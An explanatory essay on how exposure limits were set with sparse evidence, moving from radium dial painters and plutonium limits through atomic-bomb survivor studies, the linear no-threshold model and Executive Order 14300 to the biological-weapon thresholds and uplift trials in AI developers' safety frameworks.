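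The body quickly excretes most swallowed radium. But radium resembles calcium chemically, so some of it settles in the skeleton and stays there. It emits alpha particles, which travel only five to ten cell diameters in living tissue. Clothing or dead skin can stop them, so radium outside the body does its harm mainly through more penetrating rays. Health officials in the early 1920s were mostly watching for that kind of harm. The Public Health Service spent 18 months studying the government's own radium staff, looking for burns and changes in the blood, and did not connect radium with bone.

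The dial painters' first symptoms were in the mouth. Grace Fryer, who had left the factory in 1920, went to a dentist in 1924 with severe dental problems and a wasting jaw. He had never seen anything like it, suspected the paint, and named the condition "radium jaw". *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments* (Moss and Eckhardt, 1995) reports that nine young dial painters died between 1922 and 1924, and that most of them had been diagnosed with mouth sores, decaying jaws and anaemia.

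In June 1925 the factory's chief chemist, Edwin Leman, died of anaemia. Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, autopsied him and found radium in several organs. Martland then examined a dying dial painter, Sarah Maillefer, with an electroscope, an instrument whose gold leaf moves faster when radiation is present. After her death he burned samples of her bones to ash to estimate how much radium they contained. People with radium in their bones breathe out radon, a radioactive gas that forms as radium decays, so he also tested living patients for it. His 1925 paper correctly described the disease's cause and course.

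The company, by then called U.S. Radium, hired scientists and doctors to show that the women had other illnesses. Fryer and four other women sued in 1927. In April 1928 the company's vice-president, a company consultant and a chemist who advised the firm examined all five and reported no sign of radium. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who had once worked for the company, then asked each woman to breathe over a screen of clean zinc sulphide. All five women's screens flashed under the microscope. In court, the company's lawyer made Hughes admit that she was a housewife who had not worked in a laboratory for five years. The company settled that June without admitting liability. In November two of its own experts took part in another examination, which found all five women radioactive.

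Tuberculosis had made it hard to attribute lung disease to asbestos. Jaw infections and anaemia also have many causes, but the dial painters carried the poison in their bones, and investigators could detect it in their breath. The illness had also come quickly. By 1930, about 13 years after large-scale production began, factories had banned lip-pointing and changed other practices, and very few new cases of poisoning occurred among people who started later. Some exposure continued. In a federal survey published in 1933, one worker who had started in 1927 or later was carrying 3.5 micrograms of radium.

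In 1929 Martland divided the cases into two groups, acute and chronic. The women with acute cases had fallen ill within one to seven years and died within months. They had between 10 and 100 micrograms of radium and related material in their bodies. The chronic patients seemed healthy for 5 to 15 years while their bones slowly deteriorated. Some of them developed bone cancer 12 to 23 years after exposure, with only 0.7 to 23 micrograms left in the body.

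Suppose a committee had set a limit in 1925 by applying Mutscheller's tenfold safety factor to the lowest acute burden. Even with good measurements and a correct diagnosis, the resulting limit of 1 microgram would have been too high to prevent some of the chronic cases.

### Twenty-seven people and a limit for radium

The American military again needed luminous dials in 1940, and the Navy asked Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a safety standard. According to one story, a Navy captain told Evans he could write the standard as a civilian or be drafted and write it in uniform.

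Evans had worked out how to measure the radium in a living person. He measured the radon in the patient's breath, then used a Geiger counter to detect gamma rays from the radon that had decayed inside the body. Together the measurements gave the body burden, the total amount of radium the person carried, down to about 0.1 micrograms.

The National Bureau of Standards put Evans and Martland on a committee of nine. By February 1941 it had reliable measurements and medical histories for 27 people:

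| Radium in the body | People | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 micrograms | 7 | No ill effects |
| 1.2 to 23 micrograms | 20 | Injury, of varying severity |

Nobody in the sample fell between the two groups, so the data could not show where injury began. Evans suggested a level at which the members would feel comfortable if their own wives or daughters were the workers. They agreed on 0.1 micrograms, about a tenth of the lowest burden at which they had seen harm. Evans's remark determined how much risk to accept, but Coursey notes that the members left it out of the published guidance.

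Seven healthy people are weak evidence because, by the formula behind the rule of three, seven people without injury are compatible with a true injury rate of up to 35%. Doctors later found a cancer in someone whose body contained only 0.45 micrograms of radium, within the range of the seven who had seemed well. The limit was still low enough. In 1981 Evans reported that nobody with 0.1 micrograms or less had shown symptoms, among some 2,000 radium patients researchers had observed.

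Part of the explanation is that two errors happened to make the limit much stricter, and so safer, than its tenfold margin suggests. The committee had measured the radium left in people's bodies 15 to 20 years after exposure. Their original burden had typically been 10 to 100 times larger, but employers applied the limit to new workers from the moment they took in any radium. Some of the paint had also contained mesothorium, a form of radium that decays much faster. Most of it was gone by the time of the measurements, so the committee attributed all the damage to the remaining radium, which made radium look more dangerous than it was.

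The committee also had evidence from a longer period than Mutscheller did. The earliest dial painters had started work more than 20 years before, long enough for bone cancers to appear. Evans later noticed that the cancers seemed to take longer to develop at lower doses, and suggested that at very low doses a person might die of something else first. If he was right, finding no harm at 0.1 micrograms could mean either that the dose was harmless or that the harm developed too slowly to affect the patient before death from another cause.

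### From radium to plutonium

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, began producing plutonium in a pilot reactor in the winter of 1943–44. Until then the world's supply had been a few milligrams, and nobody had fallen ill from it. In January 1944 the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had helped discover plutonium, wrote to the project's health director, Robert Stone, that he was seriously worried about his staff. Seaborg had probably learned about the dial painters from a paper Evans published in 1943.

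Plutonium and radium are both heavy metals that emit alpha particles for thousands of years, and scientists expected plutonium to settle in bone as well. Stone could therefore start from the radium limit and adjust it. A microgram of radium undergoes about 17 times as many decays per second as a microgram of plutonium. Radium's decay products emit alpha particles of their own inside the body, which raises the difference in energy by a further factor of about three. Stone concluded that plutonium was about 50 times less dangerous by weight:

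0.1 micrograms of radium × 50 = 5 micrograms of plutonium.

The project's managers adopted this figure the same month. *Continuing Metabolic Studies*, a later account of the research, also traces the first plutonium limit to the comparison with radium.

The calculation assumed that the two metals behave alike in the body, and the project set out to test this. In February 1944 Joseph Hamilton, a medical researcher at Berkeley, received 11 milligrams of plutonium, about 2% of the reactor's output so far, and gave it to rats. His experiments confirmed that plutonium collects in bone. *Distribution and Excretion of Plutonium Administered Intravenously to Man* (1950), by the biochemist Wright Langham and three colleagues, cites many other studies that found the same in different species.

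Animals excreted plutonium about ten times more slowly than radium, and much of the plutonium went to the liver. Radium spreads through the hard mineral of bone, while plutonium stays on the bone's inner surfaces, next to the marrow where blood cells form. At the Chicago laboratory, researchers injected animals with either metal and compared the lethal doses. At doses large enough to kill within 30 days, the two were about equally toxic. At lower doses plutonium was less toxic than radium, typically by a factor of about 4 rather than the 50 that Stone had calculated.

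A factor of 4 would have given a limit of 0.4 micrograms. Project scientists met in Chicago in May 1945 and failed to agree on a number. Langham then proposed 1 microgram, which he called a "conservative arbitrary limit" and thought was probably much too low. He wanted a figure laboratories could use immediately, and the project adopted his proposal in June. The plutonium factory at Hanford chose 0.5 micrograms because its remote-handling equipment made that limit feasible. After further conferences between 1949 and 1953, experts settled on about 0.65.

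To enforce the limit, doctors had to know how much plutonium a living worker was carrying. They could estimate it from urine, but only if they knew what fraction people excrete each day, and that fraction varied up to fivefold between animal species. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out. Moss and Eckhardt consider it almost certain that nobody told the patients what the substance was. Doctors had expected one man to die of stomach cancer, but he had an ulcer and lived for almost 21 years with the plutonium in his body. The results suggested that the body takes over a century to excrete half of a dose, so a worker who reached the limit could never safely return to plutonium work.

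### How well the comparison worked

Researchers at Los Alamos have followed 26 men who took in plutonium there while working on the atomic bombs in 1944–46. The estimated amounts in their bodies were near or below the limit. Most have lived longer than average, but one developed a rare bone cancer in 1989. Bone cancers kill about one person in 100,000 each year in the general population. At that rate, the chance of even one such death among 26 men over 44 years is roughly 1 in 100. The man's dose was far below the lowest at which radium had caused a bone tumour in a person, but similar to the lowest doses that had caused them in dogs. Plutonium may well have caused this cancer. Thousands of Americans went on to work with plutonium, but nothing like the dial painters' epidemic occurred.

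The radium comparison worked fairly well because scientists had already counted the harm from radium, including cancers that took two decades to appear, and because plutonium harms the body in broadly the same way. They could also give both metals to animals and compare the results. Within 18 months, those experiments showed that Stone's factor of 50 was wrong, without anyone having to wait for workers to fall ill. Mutscheller had no comparable evidence when he used reddened skin as a proxy for every kind of harm. Nobody had yet compared skin reddening with deaths from cancer.

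Luck and better equipment also helped. The radium limit had a large safety margin that nobody knew about, which carried over to the plutonium limit, and a new laboratory at Los Alamos sharply reduced exposures after November 1945. Only about 50 American workers have exceeded the permissible dose. Moss and Eckhardt point out that people learn less about a risk when they are better protected from it. The good record therefore shows that the precautions as a whole were adequate, but not how much plutonium a person could safely carry in the body.

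### The end of "tolerance"

In August 1945 the Los Alamos safety handbook still defined a tolerance dose as one that would be "absolutely safe". Geneticists had doubted for years that a safe dose existed. In 1927 Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and experiments over the following years showed that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a safe level.

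X-rays burn the skin only above a certain dose, and larger doses cause worse burns. With mutations and the cancers that can result from them, however, the dose affects how likely the harm is but not how severe it will be, as the health physicist Ronald Kathren explains. Someone who gets leukaemia from a small dose is as ill as someone who gets it from a large one. If every dose carries some chance of such harm, the body cannot be said to tolerate any dose.

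After the war, American experts replaced "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose", which made it clearer that people were choosing to allow the exposure. In 1949 specialists from the United States, Canada and Britain met at Chalk River, Ontario, to review the evidence. They recommended a limit for bone marrow of about 150 mSv a year, half the American limit of 1934. The International Atomic Energy Agency has written that no experiment can establish a completely safe upper limit, so every standard rests partly on value judgements.

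In the early 1950s, experts worried most about inherited damage, which has never been demonstrated in people, even among the children of atomic-bomb survivors. But by about 1960, the survivors themselves were clearly developing more leukaemia than other people, and cancer became the main reason for keeping doses low.

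## Low-dose radiation: estimating harm too small to count

Most people exposed to radiation at work or in hospital receive at most a hundredth of a dose that would cause a visible rise in leukaemia, and regulators had to decide what to assume about their risk. The main source of evidence is still the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom researchers have followed for more than 75 years.

### The atomic-bomb survivors

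The American Atomic Bomb Casualty Commission began studying the survivors in 1947. Its early studies were short and disconnected, so in 1958, on outside advice, it began the Life Span Study, which follows a fixed group of people for life. The commission drew most of the members from the 284,000 survivors identified in a survey at the 1950 census, and added people who had been away from both cities when the bombs fell. The group eventually reached 120,321. Researchers have lost track of only 0.07% of them, according to *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025).

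Nobody in the two cities had worn a radiation meter, so investigators asked survivors where they had been standing, on which floor and facing which way. Physicists at the Nevada test site measured how much radiation passed through Japanese-style wooden houses. Both sources were used to estimate each person's dose in grays (Gy), a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. For X-rays and gamma rays, one gray corresponds to one sievert, or 1,000 mSv. About 80% of the members received less than 100 mGy, and only 2% received 1 Gy or more.

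Extra leukaemia deaths began about two years after the bombings and peaked after six to eight. Extra deaths from solid cancers, meaning tumours in organs such as the lung, stomach or breast, took about ten years to appear. The first two reports on the group showed an excess of leukaemia but no clear excess of other cancers (Ozasa, Grant and Kodama, 2018, *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*). The third report, in 1965, was the first to cover everyone then in the study, and it showed an excess of both. If the study had ended after ten years, researchers might have concluded that radiation causes leukaemia and little else.

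*A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects* reports that at 1 Gy, the risk of dying from a solid cancer is about 50% higher than normal and the risk of dying from leukaemia is about four times normal. Solid cancers still account for most of the extra cases because they are much more common. In the latest full analysis of solid cancers, published in 2017, Eric Grant and colleagues followed 105,444 cohort members from 1958 to 2009. They counted 22,538 solid cancers and attributed 992 of them to radiation.

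Nobody can say which 992 cancers the bombs caused. The figure comes from a statistical model of how many cancers the same people would have had without the bombs. It will grow, because 21% of the study's members were still alive at the end of 2020, and two-thirds of those were ten or younger when the bombs fell.

### The missing years

The study has no data from before 1950. Some 214,000 people had died in the two cities by the end of 1945, and others died of injury, infection or hunger over the next few years. Alice Stewart, a British epidemiologist, argued that the people who survived all this were unusually tough. If they were also better than average at resisting cancer, the study would underestimate the danger to everyone else. Merewether had a similar problem when he examined only the asbestos workers who were still at work.

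The gap affects leukaemia and solid cancers differently. Leukaemia was already increasing in about 1947, so the study missed some of the early cases. Few solid cancers caused by the bombs would have appeared before 1950, but the survivors may have been unusually resistant, which is hard to tell from their own records. Comparing them with people who had received radiation without living through a bombing would be more informative, and researchers later did this with nuclear workers.

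### How many people a study would need

Even from a perfect record of the survivors, we could learn little about the effects of doses of a few millisieverts. Suppose *N* people each receive a dose *D*. Without the radiation, a fraction *B* of them, or *NB* people, would die of cancer. If each sievert adds *b* to a person's chance of dying of cancer, the radiation causes *NbD* more deaths.

The number of cancer deaths in any group also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(*NB*). For the extra deaths to stand out, they should be at least *z* times as large as this variation, where *z* is usually about 2:

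*NbD* ≥ *z*√(*NB*), so *N* ≥ *z*²*B*/(*b*²*D*²).

The dose is squared, so a tenth of the dose needs a hundred times as many people.

About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so *B* is 0.2. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most countries follow, puts the added lifetime risk of cancer at 5.5% per sievert, so 0.05 is a reasonable round figure for *b*. With *z* = 2, the formula gives these minimum numbers:

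| Dose to each person | People needed | Cancer deaths without the radiation | Extra deaths | Chance variation (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Sv | 320 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 100 mSv | 32,000 | 6,400 | 160 | 80 |
| 10 mSv | 3.2 million | 640,000 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 1 mSv | 320 million | 64 million | 16,000 | 8,000 |

The study in the last row would need nearly the whole population of the United States. A much-cited 2003 review of low-dose risks by David Brenner and colleagues gave sample sizes of 500 people at 1 Sv, 50,000 at 100 mSv and about 5 million at 10 mSv. The formula gives exactly these numbers if *z* is 2.5.

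In practice, studies need more people than the table shows. With *z* = 2, about half of studies would miss a real effect. The formula also assumes that investigators know *B* exactly and can wait until everyone has died. If they have to estimate *B* from an unexposed group of the same size, the total at 10 mSv rises fourfold, to nearly 13 million.

Even with more people, investigators could mistake a small difference in smoking or diet for an effect of radiation. At 10 mSv, the radiation would raise the share of people dying of cancer from 20% to 20.05%. If smoking adds 15 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, one extra smoker among every 300 people in the exposed group would produce the same increase without any radiation. Investigators rarely know people's smoking habits that precisely, let alone their diets.

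Of the ways in which outcome feedback can fail, this is mainly dilution, with decades of delay added.

### The linear no-threshold model

Regulators fill the gap with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is harmless. Researchers fit a line to the survivors' data at doses where there are enough cancers to count, and regulators extend it down to zero. The ICRP explains, in a passage quoted by the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the survivors' solid cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

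If a million people each receive 1 mSv, the linear no-threshold (LNT) model implies about 50 extra cancer deaths. About 200,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, give or take several hundred, so counting deaths could not confirm the extra 50 or rule them out.

When the NRC last revised its main radiation rules, in 1991, it wrote that scientists had not firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It adopted the model "as a policy matter" because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold. In the Red Book's terms, the risk assessment itself contained an assumption that someone had to choose.

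The line's slope also involves a choice. At 1 Gy, a 50% increase on a baseline of 20% would add 10 percentage points, roughly twice the ICRP's figure. The figures differ mostly because the ICRP halves the slope for small or slowly delivered doses, on the view that cells have time to repair some of the damage. The NRC describes the size of this correction as a matter of scientific judgement.

The best argument for LNT comes from how radiation damages cells. A single particle or ray can break a strand of DNA. At a lower dose, fewer cells are hit, but each hit is no weaker. NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold would exist only if cells repaired all damage at low doses or if a single hit could never cause harm. They thought both unlikely because the body's defences against tumours are efficient but can fail.

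There is also a mathematical argument, which the statistician Kenny Crump and three colleagues set out in 1976. Let *f*(*x*) be the risk of cancer from a total amount of cell damage *x*. Everyone already has some damage, *x*₀, from natural radiation, chemicals and ordinary cell division. If radiation adds a small amount *d* of the same kind of damage, the extra risk is

*f*(*x*₀ + *d*) − *f*(*x*₀) ≈ *f*′(*x*₀) × *d*,

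which is proportional to *d* even if *f* is curved. For this to fail, radiation would have to cause cancer in some separate way, or the existing damage would have to lie in a flat part of the curve. A fifth of people die of cancer, so a flat curve seems unlikely. But the argument does not reveal the slope. If *f* curves upwards, the true slope near zero could be much lower than the one that researchers measure at high doses.

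Scientists who favour a threshold point to evidence that cells respond differently to low doses, by switching on repair enzymes and by destroying themselves when badly damaged. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine concluded that these defences probably make LNT overestimate the harm from low doses. The survivors' data are also not perfectly linear. Grant and colleagues found that men's risk curved upwards with dose, while women's was consistent with a straight line. Kamiya and colleagues report that the best model for one common skin cancer has a threshold at 0.63 Gy.

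Radioactive sand on the coast of Kerala, in southern India, gives some residents several times the usual dose of natural radiation. Raghu Ram Nair and colleagues (2009) followed about 70,000 people there and found no increase in cancer with dose. Their best estimate was a 13% decrease per gray, but the 95% interval ran from a 58% decrease to a 46% increase. The top of that range is close to the 47% increase in cancer cases per gray among the bomb survivors. The Kerala result is therefore some evidence against a slope as steep as the survivors', but it is compatible with one half as steep.

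Some researchers go further and argue that low doses are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes a report of unusually low cancer death rates around Misasa, a Japanese spa known for its radon. Six years later, a second report compared residents of high-radon and low-radon homes and found no difference.

The case for some risk at low doses is stronger than the case for a threshold, mainly because of the cell biology and because atomic bomb survivors' risk still rose with dose below 100 mGy. Any threshold would be no higher than about 10 mSv, according to a 2020 analysis that the NRC cites. How steeply risk rises with dose is much less certain, and the linear no-threshold (LNT) model remains an assumption in the dose range that matters most to the public.

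### X-rays in pregnancy

A low-dose effect is easier to detect in people who rarely get cancer from other causes. Alice Stewart had studied one such group, children, before she criticised the survivor study. In the 1950s, doctors often X-rayed pregnant women to check the baby's position, which gave the fetus a dose of about 10 mGy.

Stewart and her colleagues at Oxford traced children in England and Wales who had died of leukaemia or another cancer between 1953 and 1955, before their tenth birthday, and matched each one with a healthy child. Local health officers asked the mothers of both children the same questions about their lives and pregnancies. In the first results, published in 1956, 85 of the 547 mothers whose children had died reported an abdominal X-ray during the pregnancy, compared with 45 of the 547 other mothers. Children X-rayed before birth seemed about twice as likely to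 die of cancer as other children.

The formula shows why investigators could detect the effect of such a small dose. About 1.5 in 1,000 children develop cancer, and later researchers estimated that radiation in the womb adds about 6 percentage points to that risk per gray. At those rates, investigators would need only about 17,000 X-rayed children to see the effect of 10 mGy, compared with 3.2 million adults. They reduced the work further by starting from the children who had died.

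Critics suspected that mothers whose children had died of cancer had searched their memories for X-rays harder than other mothers had. In 1962 the American epidemiologist Brian MacMahon tested this with hospital records, which staff had written before anyone knew which children would become ill. Among some 730,000 births in the north-eastern United States, he found cancer death rates about 40% higher in children X-rayed before birth. This suggested that the link was real but that Stewart's first figure was too high. As her survey grew, its estimate also fell to about 40%.

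Richard Doll, who had studied the Rochdale asbestos workers, was among the early doubters. In 1960 he and two colleagues reported on about 39,000 children whose mothers had been X-rayed. They found 9 leukaemia deaths, when 10.5 would be expected if X-rays had no effect. The study was too small to rule out a 40% increase in risk, even though its result looked like a refutation. With an increase that large, the expected number would have been 14.7, and there would still be about a one-in-12 chance of finding nine or fewer deaths.

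Another possibility was that doctors had X-rayed women because something was already wrong. But doctors routinely X-rayed mothers to confirm a twin pregnancy, even when there were no complications, and X-rayed twins showed a similar excess of cancer. In 1997 Doll and Richard Wakeford reviewed the evidence and concluded that a dose of about 10 mGy in the womb increases the risk of childhood cancer.

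Some specialists still hesitate because survivors who were in the womb when the bombs fell had very few childhood cancers. Kamiya and colleagues estimate that there were about 3,600 of these survivors, and say that leukaemia is too rare to analyse in so small a group. Childhood deaths before 1950 could also have gone uncounted. Stewart's work is therefore good evidence against a threshold above 10 mGy for the fetus, but weaker evidence about adults, whose cells divide more slowly.

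### Nuclear workers

Nuclear workers are adults who receive small doses over many years, and their employers give them personal dose meters. Early studies gave unstable results. *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* describes one of 407,391 workers in 15 countries, which found that the cancer death rate rose by 97% per sievert. When the investigators removed the Canadian workers, whose dose records were doubtful, the result was no longer statistically significant. *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018) covers 167,003 British workers, followed for an average of 32 years, and reports an increase of 28% per sievert, with a 90% interval from 6% to 53%.

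The largest recent study is INWORKS, which pools nuclear workers from France, Britain and the United States. David Richardson and colleagues published its updated results on solid cancer in the *BMJ* in 2023. Of the 309,932 workers followed, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The researchers compared workers with higher and lower doses, rather than workers with the general population, because people fit enough for such jobs tend to live longer than the general population. To allow for latency, they ignored doses from the most recent ten years.

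Deaths from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% interval from 27% to 77%. At the average dose of about 20 mGy, the increase would be about 1%. Differences in smoking or in exposure to asbestos, which was common in nuclear plants, could easily produce an effect of that size. To check for this, Richardson and colleagues left out deaths from lung cancer and from cancer of the lung's lining, and the result changed only modestly.

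The researchers could detect such a small average effect because the doses varied widely. The information each worker provides grows with the square of the dose, so one person who received 200 mGy provides about as much as a hundred who received 20 mGy. Much of the evidence therefore came from the more heavily exposed workers. When the researchers included only doses below 100 mGy, the estimated risk per gray roughly doubled and became less precise. Below 20 mGy, the interval was wide enough to include no effect.

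*Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* (Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) had earlier compared the workers with bomb survivors of similar ages. Solid cancer deaths rose by 28% per gray among the survivors and by 29% among the workers. The workers had not lived through a bombing, so the similar results make it less likely that Stewart's selection effect badly distorted the survivor study. But the interval for the workers runs from 7% to 53%, so the survivors' figure could still be too low by almost half. The similar results also weaken the case for halving the estimated risk per gray when a dose is spread over years.

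These studies have lowered the dose at which researchers can detect harm, from several hundred millisieverts to perhaps 50 or 100. People living near nuclear plants receive much smaller doses.

### Executive Order 14300

In 2015 three groups of petitioners asked the NRC to abandon LNT, partly on the grounds that low doses are beneficial. The NRC refused in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for that claim. On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to "reconsider reliance on" LNT. The order is part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, and some of the demand for electricity comes from AI data centres.

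The order also covers ALARA ("as low as is reasonably achievable"), a rule that the NRC bases on LNT. ALARA requires operators to reduce doses further below the dose limits where they reasonably can. Reducing a dose that is already within the limits is worthwhile at a small cost if every dose carries some risk, but it achieves nothing if the dose is already below a threshold for harm.

Miranda Bogen points out in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* that the order cited no supporting evidence and was not a response to new data on cancer. She says it instructs the NRC to adopt limits based on a threshold, but its wording is a little weaker, requiring the agency to "specifically consider" fixed limits.

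In a proposal published on 15 July 2026, the NRC found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no suitable alternative to LNT, and said it would keep using a linear model. But the proposal would remove ALARA from the agency's regulations. Operators would instead take specified precautions as doses passed certain levels, which the NRC calls a graded approach. The agency argues that inspectors and operators had neglected the "reasonably" in ALARA, and that some companies were spending far more to avoid each unit of dose than its own guidance recommends. It estimates that the change would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year.

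McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters the exposure standards would not change. The standard limits would stay the same, but the proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if they stayed within multi-year limits, and operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases. Existing safety programmes would still comply, and companies could continue to do more than the rules require. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, objects that the agency is weakening protection while confirming the science behind it. The Department of Energy, which has its own radiation rules, went further in January 2026 and dropped ALARA without a direct replacement, according to the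 law firm Pillsbury.

The order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for final rules. In July, a timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an organisation that promotes advanced reactors, listed the final radiation rule for 31 December. By September the Alliance had moved the date to 17 February 2027. On that schedule, the rule is still a proposal in December 2026, and ALARA remains in force for companies the NRC licenses.

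The president's order has therefore not replaced LNT. The NRC examined the evidence and declined to assert a threshold, which suggests that the studies of survivors and workers still limited what it could plausibly claim. But the order did lead the agency to propose a different response to the same evidence. In 2021 the NRC defended ALARA as a requirement for reasonable measures. Five years later it still described ALARA that way but proposed to remove the rule, citing problems with how people applied it. No new count of cancers in those five years had shown that reducing low doses was useless.

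Counting deaths is unlikely to show who was right. In its press release, the NRC says that keeping ALARA can add costs "without a measurable safety benefit". At low doses, the benefit would be almost impossible to measure even if it were real. Suppose the change led 100,000 workers to receive an extra 1 mSv a year for 40 years. LNT implies about 200 cancer deaths on top of the roughly 20,000 that would occur anyway. Chance alone would often move the total by 140 in either direction, so in the 2070s the same death records could fit what both supporters and critics of the rule had expected.

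## Biological-weapon thresholds in AI safety frameworks

Researchers estimate the harm from low-dose radiation by extrapolating from cancers counted at higher doses. AI developers have no comparable cases on which to base their biological-weapon thresholds, because nobody has publicly documented a mass-casualty attack that an AI model made possible. Since May 2025, Anthropic has kept some of its models under tighter restrictions because it could not show that they were below such a threshold.

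### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers weapons that people already know how to make. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce, world-leading human experts, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one.

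Anthropic defines several of the terms in CB-2. A well-funded team has, for example, millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. The specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic gives no number for "significantly" in CB-1.

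The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. Its "Critical" level includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

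All these definitions depend on uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance over what they could do without it. To see why a figure for uplift would not settle whether a model is too dangerous, suppose that *N* people a year seriously try to start an epidemic and each has a chance *p* of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is *Np* a year. If a model multiplies everyone's chance of success by *u*, it adds

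(*u* − 1)*Np*

expected attacks a year. A model that doubles the chance of success (*u* = 2) adds one attack in a thousand years if *Np* is 0.001, and one in twenty years if *Np* is 0.05. A trial can estimate *u*, at least for some of the steps. Only a record of attempts and attacks could supply *N* and *p*, and a model might also raise *N* by encouraging people who would otherwise not have tried.

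| Threshold wording | Record that would give it a value |
|---|---|
| "Significantly help" (Anthropic, CB-1) | Attempts with and without AI, and how many succeeded |
| "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" (Anthropic, CB-1) | Deaths from the attacks that succeeded |
| "Functionally substitute" (Anthropic, CB-2) | New weapons made by teams with a specialist and by teams with only a model |
| Additional expected harm on a severe scale (Google DeepMind) | All of the above, over many years |

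In the CB-1 threshold, "significantly help" combines an estimate of what a model can do with a choice about how much risk to accept. Two people who disagree about whether a model has crossed CB-1 may disagree about either one, and the wording doesn't make clear which. With Britain's 2-fibre asbestos limit, by contrast, critics could attack the estimate of harm without arguing about how much harm to accept.

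### Tests, experts and trials

Evidence from knowledge tests takes the fewest resources to gather. The Virology Capabilities Test contains difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model in the original study answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it was. In an uplift trial, investigators randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results.

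Developers keep having to invent new tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a test based on 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis, and it cannot have read the answers. Another OpenAI test measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology, which the company calls a "useful proxy" for open-ended scientific creativity. OpenAI can check the model's predictions against the real experiments, but not whether models with higher scores lead to more attacks. Doctors who use blood pressure as a proxy, by contrast, can compare it with records of strokes.

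A low score on a knowledge test is more informative than a high one. A model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, so developers could use a low score to conclude that the model has not reached the threshold. A high score doesn't establish whether the model could guide a beginner through months of practical work.

### The activation of May 2025

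When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards that it calls ASL-3. These include access controls, better protection against theft of the model, and classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic did this because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic training make biological weapons. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold.

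Part of the evidence was a trial Anthropic described in the system card for Opus 4, the report it published with the model. Small groups of participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without the new safeguards. An outside firm graded the plans. The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times the internet group's score.

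Anthropic had estimated in advance that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The result for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but with such small groups the true ratio could easily have been above it. Both limits came from a simple model that used the number of people with scientific training, the frequency of terrorism and the number of deaths in past attacks. Anthropic had therefore estimated *N* and *p* mostly from non-biological attacks.

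Writing a plan for graders also falls far short of making a weapon. In an earlier trial that Anthropic described in March 2025, even the best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail.

Anthropic (2026) later called its decisions in such cases precautionary. Under the early radiation limits, by contrast, the absence of visible injury was a reason to allow an exposure. Anthropic's rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so inconclusive evidence leads to stricter safeguards. This is probably the better default when the first failure could be an epidemic, but it means Anthropic could activate the safeguards without anyone establishing that Opus 4 was dangerous.

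### An eight-week laboratory trial

A month later, a randomised trial began in which beginners worked in a real laboratory, some of them with access to Opus 4 and other leading models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. After everyone had four hours of training in using AI models, 76 worked with the internet alone and 77 with the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

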